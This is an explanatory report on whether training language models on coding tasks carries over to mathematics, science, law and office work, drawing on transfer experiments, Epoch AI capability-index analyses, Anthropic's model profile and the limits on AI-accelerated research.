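The researchers first compared 18 open-weight models with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains the models had practised and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere, but results varied widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points on coding tests and lost 23 on the rest, while a related model with 14 billion gained about 25 on coding and 24 on the rest. Swings this large probably depend more on whether a model answers in the expected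 format than on its knowledge.

In a more informative controlled experiment, they trained three copies of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 40,000 problems each: one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy questions. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on code helped less reliably with mathematics. Both of these models got worse at legal, financial and medical questions as a group. The gap between practised and unpractised domains widened as training went on, then levelled off.

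This experiment is the best direct evidence against far transfer from code, but it was unlikely to detect any benefit from code on knowledge-heavy questions, because the copy of the model that practised those questions also got worse at them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may know too little law and medicine, and reinforcement learning doesn't give it new texts to learn from. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B, its score on unpractised domains rose by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

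The training method may also affect transfer. Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example solutions. Reinforcement learning transferred better to other domains, according to a summary in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). One plausible reason is that practising on its own attempts strengthens approaches a model already uses, while imitation pulls it towards someone else's style.

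### The order of training

A company that expands beyond its first domain needs to know how later training affects the earlier skill. Yang and colleagues studied this in the base model Qwen3-4B, using 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, but no coding problems.

Training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83.3 per cent on mathematics and 40.8 per cent on science, slightly better than training on either alone. In the reverse order, the model scored 77.8 per cent on mathematics and 25.4 per cent on science. The mathematics training had erased nearly half of the model's gain in science. Science training hurt performance on logic whether it came before or after the logic training.

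When three domains were trained in sequence, the worst order tested left the logic score at 63.8 per cent, while mixing science, mathematics and logic from the start raised it to 95.4 per cent. Only mathematics did slightly better in the best sequence than in the mixture. A coding company that later adds accounting would be wise to keep training its model on code, which makes expansion more expensive. Training on every domain from the start would avoid much of the problem, but the company would no longer be concentrating on one domain.

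### From one coding task to another

Transfer is easiest to find within programming, though even there it sometimes fails. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to imitate successful work from stronger models. The training tasks, none of which required fixing a bug, included finding a function from a description and adding a comment to it, finding the code responsible for a reported bug, and tracing which functions a given function calls.

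After training on 4,470 examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B improved from 7.0 to 32.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing. It also improved from 9.0 to 16.9 per cent at writing tests and from 8.3 to 13.5 per cent at building software libraries. The transfer is large, though it is near transfer, since every task involves working in a code repository.

To find out why, Xie and colleagues then varied the training examples and tested on a smaller, easier set of issues. Transfer collapsed when the model wrote its plan in a message instead of editing a file, even though finding the right code took the same reasoning. Single-file programming exercises barely helped, even when each was placed inside an otherwise empty repository. Longer examples worked better than short ones. Examples from 500 repositories worked better than the same number from seven, but training on the repositories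 used in the test gave no advantage.

They attribute these results to steps that different jobs share. About 70 per cent of an agent's actions in the tests involved reasoning, exploring a repository or writing a solution, and the training tasks exercised all three. A model that practises only the last step of one job may do worse at another. Training on bug fixes from the SWE-Gym data set raised the same model's bug-fixing score to 20.6 per cent but lowered its test-writing score from 9.0 to 2.8.

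In October 2026, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen tested near transfer on a much larger model. They work at Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and so benefits if its tasks prove effective. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, with reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of requested features that worked, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

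The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. Its score rose from 60.1 to 64.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of harder repository issues, and from 67.4 to 82.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work through typed commands. The 20-point gain represents only four more very long projects, as the model finished five out of 20 instead of one. Mehta and colleagues trained one model and ran each test once, but the combined result is too strong to attribute to chance. It also holds for the benchmarks released after they had collected their training data.

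Mehta and colleagues then compared records of the model's work before and after training. In half of its failed attempts on DeepSWE, a benchmark for building new features, the original model had passed at least 86 per cent of the relevant tests. In one task with 20 requirements, it put two functions in the wrong place, which caused all 16 of its failed tests. The trained model checked its work against the whole specification. When it had to write a decompression program with nothing to test it on, it first wrote a compressor to create the test files. They conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and already had most of the technical knowledge.

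Some of the Terminal-Bench tasks involve scientific computing, hardware or media. The improvement there modestly supports SpaceXAI's argument that coding gives a model a way to do other work. But all six benchmarks require the model to write or run software, so they don't measure whether it got better at work that doesn't involve code.

### From code to office work, and back

Xiaomi claims wider transfer for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments, after which the model also improved at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Code-first companies predict just this mixture of near and farther transfer. But this is a developer's account of its own model, and general reasoning benchmarks are still very different from professional work such as legal practice.

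Xiaomi didn't rely on this transfer when it built the finished model. It trained separate specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, reasoning and safety, then taught a single student model to imitate each one in its own field. It did this because improving one skill often made others worse, which the report calls the "see-saw" effect. On two tests of broad knowledge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the report lists the student itself as the best available teacher, so training on code had apparently brought no extra gain there. The finished model's creative writing score also fell, from 90.1 to 86.2 per cent.

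A second Surge AI experiment tested transfer in the opposite direction. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and similar work, but no software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro still rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent, or about 42 more issues out of 731. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent, or only two or three more tasks.

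The model also ran formal tests in 73.3 per cent of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 37.5 per cent, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. It had apparently learned from office work to check its results before finishing, but it had not learned new programming techniques.

This is farther transfer than in the coding study, though not as far as it first looks. The office tasks included typed commands and file systems, which programmers also use. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 examples from Kimi K2.6, a stronger model that may have passed on some habits from its own training in code. Mehta and colleagues trained only one model and didn't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

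The direction of transfer also weakens the argument for starting with code. If learning office work improves coding, then transfer is not a reason to start with programming in particular. A company could choose whichever work has the best supply of tasks and customers, which might still be programming.

The table puts the main results together. "Between" means transfer among short problems with checkable answers, and effects are in percentage points.

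| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Effect | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Code | MATH500 | +3.0 | Between |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Code | MATH500 | −5.6 | Between |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Mathematics | Short coding exercises | −3.2 | Between |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, base | Other domains | Mathematics, code, science | Clear gains | Between |
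| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, base | Other domains | Logic, simulation, tables | Little gain | Between |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | Algorithms | Algebra | +29.1 | Between |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics or code | Law, finance, medicine | Losses | Far |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, base | Logic | MATH500 | +24.2 | Between |
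| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, base | Mathematics | Logic | +9.0 | Between |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Finding, annotating and writing functions | Fixing bugs | +25.4 | Near |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Fixing bugs (SWE-Gym) | Writing tests | −6.2 | Near |
| Mehta and colleagues, coding study | Kimi K2.7 Code | Expert-written coding tasks | Six coding benchmarks | +4.7 to +20.0 | Near |
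| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | MiMo-V2-Flash | Coding-agent tasks | Other agent tasks, mathematics, reasoning | Gains, by the developer's account | Near to far |
| Mehta and colleagues, office study | Qwen3.5-122B | Office tasks | SWE-Bench Pro | +5.8 | Fairly far |

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the models had already learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues found that training on logic raised MATH500 scores by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics. The model is unlikely to have learned algebra from logic puzzles. It had probably seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and training on almost any task helped it use that knowledge better. Logic puzzles are rarer in pretraining text, and training on mathematics raised the logic score by only 9.0 points, compared with 76.6 from training on logic.

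Cheng and colleagues reach the same explanation. They also let a model try each problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only makes a model more reliable, the original model should catch up with the trained one when given enough attempts. On AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up at 64 attempts, but the larger one did not. On Zebra puzzles, training on all six domains enabled both sizes to solve problems that the original models could not. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach new skills, but apparently does so mainly in the domains where the model practises.

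Pretraining can't explain everything, because models have also read plenty of law and medicine, and Hu and colleagues found no benefit there. Some work depends mostly on knowing facts, and reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. Partial credit carries somewhat more, but the total from the roughly 14,000 attempts in Mehta and colleagues' coding study is still tiny compared with the information in a medical textbook. Mehta and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original model unchanged, which suggests that the training changed how the model works more than what it knows.

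Habits take much less information to learn. Over a few thousand attempts, a model can learn to read the whole request, examine the existing work before changing it and test the result. These habits are useful in both code repositories and spreadsheets, and they may account for most of the transfer in the Surge AI studies. If so, transfer from code should help most in jobs where models know enough but work carelessly, and least where they lack facts or judgement. Bad habits can presumably spread in the same way.

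The format of a task can hide or exaggerate this transfer. Xie and colleagues' models needed to practise editing files before their skill at finding code was useful. Li and colleagues' base model lost points in mathematics partly because code training had changed how it presented its answers. Instruction-tuned models have fewer such problems, which helps explain why the scores of the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B moved in opposite directions after identical training.

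The effect of model size is less clear. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the domains they had practised, without a matching gain in other domains, and Cheng and colleagues saw little difference between models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The studies of models with more than 100 billion parameters report broader improvement, but they also used longer tasks, more tools and models with more previous training, any of which could explain the result.

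### What small models can't show about the largest ones

The most careful experiments on transfer between domains used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Frontier models have far more knowledge for training to bring out, so training on code might help them in law even though the same training didn't help a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They have also learned to present their answers properly, so they wouldn't show the large swings that made some of the small-model results hard to interpret.

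Transfer could also be weaker in the most capable models. A model that already checks its work and finishes what it starts has less to gain from more training in these habits. Kimi K2.7 Code still failed many tasks by narrow margins, but its successors may not, and further training on programming might then mostly improve programming. Experiments on small models can't settle this either, because those models haven't yet made the easy improvements.

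The tasks also differ. Many of the small models wrote a single answer to a short question, while a commercial coding agent may work for hours, recover from mistakes and decide what to do next. The Surge AI studies suggest that this kind of persistence can transfer, but a mathematics competition hardly tests it.

A better experiment would start with two copies of a large instruction-tuned model. One would practise coding, and the other would spend the same amount of compute on a task such as reviewing contracts. Researchers would then test both copies and the original model on new contracts. If the coding copy closed much of the gap between the original and the contract-trained copy, code-first companies would have evidence that coding skill carries over to contract review. Hu and colleagues came closest to this design, but with a model almost 700 times smaller than Kimi K2.7 Code. The main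 obstacle may be writing thousands of contract tasks with grades that lawyers would accept. Cost is probably a smaller problem, since Mehta and colleagues trained the trillion-parameter model on 64 chips.

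## What the scores of released models say about carry-over

Outsiders can't retrain a large laboratory's models with and without training on code, as researchers have done with small models. But scores are public for nearly every important model, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, measured carry-over by comparing how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that both benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that one order doesn't help predict the other. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as programming and mathematics. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore typically predicts its rank in a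 different category almost as well as its rank in the same category.

Much of the correlation probably comes from the passage of time, so it doesn't prove the transfer that a code-first company hopes for. One of the benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer model would score higher on almost any test. Height and vocabulary are similarly correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age, though learning words doesn't make a child taller. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, and that some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common.

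### One number for dozens of tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what a single score leaves out.

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Epoch kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. The method then gives each benchmark a weight, chosen to spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. These totals are the first component. The second component is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Later components are built the same way.

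The first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores, much more than it would if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills. The 12 benchmarks that mattered most to it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, to 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA. SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23. A model with a high total is therefore good at nearly everything the benchmarks test, so Epoch AI calls this component "general capability". Epoch also ran the analysis on a table of random numbers of the same shape. Compared with those results, the second component barely stood out, and the rest looked like noise.

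The first component may be somewhat exaggerated because gaps were filled with scores from similar models. This assumes that models alike on some tests are alike on others, which is part of what the analysis is meant to test. Even so, the filling alone is unlikely to produce a component this large.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer that raises this ability improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. They do so because their customers want models that can do many things.

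Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on both coding and law. In the deep world, its developer trains it only on code, and both scores rise to 60. In the contingent world, the developer trains it separately on code and on law, and both scores also rise to 60. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which happened. Adding more benchmarks or more models doesn't help if every developer invests in every field at once.

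Training on a single task has produced both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world. One reason is that developers spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which would be an odd use of money if practice on code improved everything. This spending is suggestive but not conclusive, because a developer might buy such environments even if transfer were strong, to get ahead of a rival in a profitable field.

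In the deep world, a coding company following the domain-first strategy could reach general AI by continuing to improve its first product's model. In the contingent world, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." The coding product would then help mainly by providing the money.

One way to tell the worlds apart would be to test models on a skill so unusual that no developer has trained for it. If the scores still followed general capability, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Another way is to look at a developer that invested unevenly. In the deep world, its models should roughly match other models with the same general score on the skills it neglected, while in the contingent world they should do worse.

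### Anthropic's uneven profile

Anthropic is the best available test case for carry-over, because it concentrated on coding agents for commercial and research reasons while its main rivals spread their efforts more widely. The test is imperfect because Claude was always a general model and Anthropic doesn't publish how much training it devotes to each subject.

In 2025, a contributor to an online forum suspected that Anthropic was making its models more able without making them more intelligent. The contributor compared the length of the tasks each model could complete, many of them programming tasks, with its score on a home-made test of unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell roughly along a line. Later Claude models could complete longer tasks than their problem-solving scores predicted, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the unfamiliar problems than its predecessor.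 The contributor called the idea speculative, and the evidence came from only a handful of models and an unfinished test. On the much broader ECI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 and its predecessor 134.3, according to Epoch AI's data, so the model had not become less capable overall.

The second component in the principal component analysis, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", is better evidence of specialisation. Models score highly on it if they are good at operating a computer, doing simulated office work and playing Factorio, a game about building factories, but comparatively bad at understanding video, predicting where a ball will fall and solving the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

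Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic worked on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. That seems right, but the component is only borderline significant, and no coding benchmark is among its largest weights. Claude's strength at desktop and office tasks could have carried over from coding agents, which also work in many steps and use tools, but Anthropic could just as well have trained for those tasks directly.

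Epoch later measured the difference in each subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the index predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability. For example, if the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.1, a model with an ability of 160 should score about 73 per cent. To get a mathematics score, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and finds the ability that best fits the model's mathematics results alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

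Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applied this to Anthropic's models in May. In most generations, Claude did better at software engineering than its general score predicted, and worse at mathematics. Such a lasting difference would be surprising in the deep world. It fits a world where models improve most at the skills their developer works on. But Claude would also look weak at mathematics if rivals had invested heavily in it, because the index compares models with one another.

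The gap in mathematics then narrowed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, released in February and April 2026, had mathematics scores within one point of their general scores, and both were still unusually good at software. Either coding practice had begun to improve mathematics or Anthropic had started working harder on mathematics, and the scores don't show which. The method also can't show whether mathematics and software improved at the same absolute pace, because Epoch AI scales every subject to rise with the general index.

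### Coding and science scores in 34 models

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, took a simpler approach and compared two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified for coding and GPQA Diamond for science, across 34 models from ten developers. The correlation was 0.72, which means that coding scores account for about half of the variation in science scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The line that best fits the data is:

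predicted GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench, for which the line predicts a GPQA score of 87.9. It scored 87.0, which is 0.9 points below the line. Amin uses this distance as a measure of emphasis. Google's models averaged 5.5 points above the line, while Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points below it, a position Amin describes as "coding-rich".

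The result for Anthropic depends partly on an error. Amin's data list a GPQA score of 74.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which puts it 13.1 points below the line, but Anthropic's system card for the model reports 89.9. With the correct figure, the model is 2.7 points above the same line and Anthropic's average deficit shrinks to 4.7 points, which Amin would count as balanced because it is under five.

The correction also changes the history. Amin describes Anthropic as swinging repeatedly between coding and science, with Sonnet 4.6 as the most extreme swing towards coding. Without the error, the main trend is much plainer:

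| Claude model | Distance from the line, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (corrected) | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +2.9 |

Claude models moved from well below the line to slightly above it, except for Haiku, Anthropic's small model, which probably knows less science. This agrees with Epoch's finding that Claude's weakness outside software was fading by early 2026.

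Even the early deficit may have little to do with coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 9.8 points below the line and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 12.1 below, though neither company was known for favouring code over science. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, was 10.6 points above the line. A model's distance from the line seems to depend heavily on how much it reasons. Amin's figures for GPT-5.4 support this. Letting the same model do more computing raised its GPQA score from 84.2 to 92.0, a gain larger than Anthropic's average deficit.

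This comparison is also becoming less useful. The five best coding models in Amin's data scored within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the benchmark can no longer rank its top entries. For recent models, the distance from the line mostly measures how well they answer science questions.

### How a coding specialist reached the top of a general index

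No Claude model had the highest ECI score between September 2024 and June 2026. Anthropic's models were usually a few points behind the leader until Claude Fable 5 took the lead. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Less than a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

| Claude model | Released | ECI | Best earlier model | Difference |
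|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | o1, 142.7 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | o3, 147.1 | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | −4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | +0.8 |
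| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | +5 |

Epoch AI found that the highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a four-point deficit amounts to about three and a half months of progress. Concentrating on code evidently didn't leave Anthropic far behind in general ability, even before it took the lead. This gives the domain-first strategy only modest support, because the index includes coding benchmarks, which give a coding specialist some credit for its specialty, and because by 2026 Anthropic had the revenue to invest in many subjects.

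The timing also suggests that more than coding practice was involved. Fable 5 scored nearly five points higher than Opus 4.8, though Anthropic released it only 12 days later. Fable belongs to a separate line of models, so differences in how Anthropic built the two lines are a likelier explanation than 12 more days of practice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports gains in vision and reasoning as well as coding, and says that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Vision and advanced mathematics had both been weak points in the Claudiness analysis.

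Models sold specifically for coding have scored both above and below general-purpose models from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest ECI score of any model when it came out in February 2026, at 156.2, nearly three points above the general-purpose GPT-5.2. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scored 150.5, slightly below the 151.0 of Kimi K2.6, released two months earlier. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates could explain either difference. Specialising in code doesn't seem to stop a model from being broadly capable, but it doesn't reliably improve its general capability either.

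### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had discovered, in his words, "working with Claude". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) reports that the method extends to the generalized hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

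Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that he released the proof only as code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The code was 17 million lines long. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules passed formal checks, including some by two independent programs. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they had full confidence in the proof, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026).

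The proof looks like strong evidence of far transfer, because a company best known for coding helped solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. There are at least two other explanations, and more than one may be true.

Claude's mathematics lagged behind its coding for several generations. If practice on code had taught it mathematics, the two should have improved together from the start. Transfer might grow stronger as models improve, and smaller models do show some of it. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that training on software engineering raised two Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 by 8 and 12 points while hardly changing their recall of facts. But MATH-500 consists of school competition problems, and *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) found that narrow training on SWE-bench tasks didn't improve even general coding ability.

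Direct work on mathematics is a simpler explanation. Computer-checked proofs provide a reliable reward for reinforcement learning, so any large developer can train on them, and Anthropic was clearly interested in the subject. Its rivals also made rapid progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists the model's new results in geometry, group theory and several other fields. Google DeepMind's systems had earlier reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers can therefore reach advanced mathematics without focusing on coding products. This doesn't rule out transfer, because OpenAI and Google also train their models on plenty of code.

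Code was certainly useful as a tool. Lean is a programming language, and a proof of 17 million lines is an enormous software project that has to be divided into modules, debugged and kept consistent. A model with the same mathematical insight but poor programming skills could not have produced it. But Lean only checks whether a proof is correct and doesn't supply the idea behind it. Anthropic draws this distinction in its account of turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code. In that case the mathematics already existed and only the verification was new, whereas the Riemann proof required new mathematics as well.

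An earlier attempt shows more of how Claude works on such problems. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent. According to MindStudio, an AI software company, a staff member who was not a mathematician ran the session, mostly by telling Claude to keep going. Sixty copies of the model tried about 650 approaches that failed, ran around 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts.

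Coding helped Claude test ideas with little effort and discard the bad ones, much as SpaceXAI argues it helps with office work. It is less clear that the scripts led to the approach that eventually worked. TechSpot quotes the mathematician James Maynard as saying that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches", including the one that worked, to deal with the full hypothesis.

Three months later, Claude worked with a number theorist, Levent Alpöge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge's expertise may explain the difference between the two attempts, but the model may also have improved between August and November. Either way, the proof is evidence of what Claude and an expert can do together, so it tests the model's own mathematical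 ability less directly than a benchmark does.

Of the three explanations, the use of code as a tool has the clearest support, because the proof itself is code. Anthropic probably invested directly in mathematics, though it hasn't disclosed how much. The proof is very weak evidence that practice on code improves mathematical thinking.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Outsiders could measure the value of code as a tool right away by giving Claude new research problems in mathematics, once with the ability to run programs and Lean and once without, and having mathematicians grade the answers. A large drop without the tools would mean that Claude's success depends on using code. Existing results provide only limited evidence of this. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 lists a score of 33.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many subjects, and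 49.0 per cent when the model could use tools, but some of that gain may come from searching the web instead of running code.

Even if a model performed well without tools, its skill could have come from practice on either code or mathematics. Only Anthropic could find out which, by training one copy of a pretrained Claude model on code alone and another on mathematics alone. Nobody has published such an experiment on a model capable of original mathematics. It would be cheaper for Anthropic to publish how many mathematical tasks each Claude model practised on. If the mathematics gap began to close before that number rose, transfer from coding would become a much better explanation. If the gap closed only afterwards, the improvement probably came from practice on mathematics.

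The full record of Alpöge's sessions would also help, because it would show who proposed the central idea, how often Claude used a program to test a conjecture, and how much of the work was translating a finished argument into Lean. The 17 million lines don't contain this information, since a proof assistant accepts a correct step no matter where it came from.

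## How coding products speed up AI research

AI researchers write software to clean data, train models and test the results, so a good coding agent can help them make the next model more general even if the agent itself is good at nothing else. If Claude can help Anthropic's researchers build a model that is better at mathematics, it matters less whether practice on code improved Claude's own mathematics.

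In this argument, the coding model is a tool for building later models, so it doesn't have to get better at other work itself, as transfer would require. For example, it might write software that collects and sorts thousands of contracts, and a later model might learn some law from them. The experiments in which training on code failed to help with legal questions therefore don't count against this argument.

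According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

A company can benefit from a coding product without selling one. Poolside's researchers could get much of the same help by subscribing to a rival's agent. The seller's advantage is that it can use its strongest models before anyone else, as Anthropic's engineers did with Claude Code. Speeding up research is therefore a good reason for an AI developer to want an excellent coding agent, but a weaker reason to make one its first product.

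### The limit set by the remaining work

Suppose an agent makes a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, if half of a research project is coding and an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. A ten-month project would then take five and a half months. Only about two weeks of that would be coding, so an agent that wrote all the code instantly would save only another two weeks.

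| Share of work made faster (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Once coding is ten times faster, speeding it up further does little to speed up research overall. A company would gain much more from an agent that could also choose experiments and interpret the results, which would raise p, the share of research work that AI speeds up, from 50 to 80 per cent and double the overall speed-up. Improving a programming tool doesn't necessarily give it those abilities.

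The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the agent's work. If checking takes an extra share r of the original project time, r must be added to the denominator. With p = 0.5 and s = 10, the speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.3 when r is 0.2 and disappears when r is 0.45.

AI laboratories cannot easily skip checking the code that agents write. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a research log kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In October 2026, Ars Technica reported on a study in which human review cancelled out the gains from faster coding. A laboratory may be able to review less than a bank does, because many experiments use code that nobody will run again. But a bug in an experiment can produce a false result, which may waste more time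 than the agent saved.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic has published more figures on this speedup than most developers. In June 2026, it reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers directed and reviewed the work, but Claude wrote most of the code, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the eightfold increase was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

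The figures soon rose. Infobae reported that Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude made over 90 per cent of code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

These numbers can't directly measure how much faster the research goes. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, engineers would have to finish eight times as many projects to merge eight times as much code. By the formula, that would be possible only if coding had taken up at least seven-eighths of their time in 2024. A 45-fold increase would require about 98 per cent, leaving about ten minutes of an eight-hour day for meetings, reading and thought. Engineers must therefore be using far more code per project than they did in 2024.

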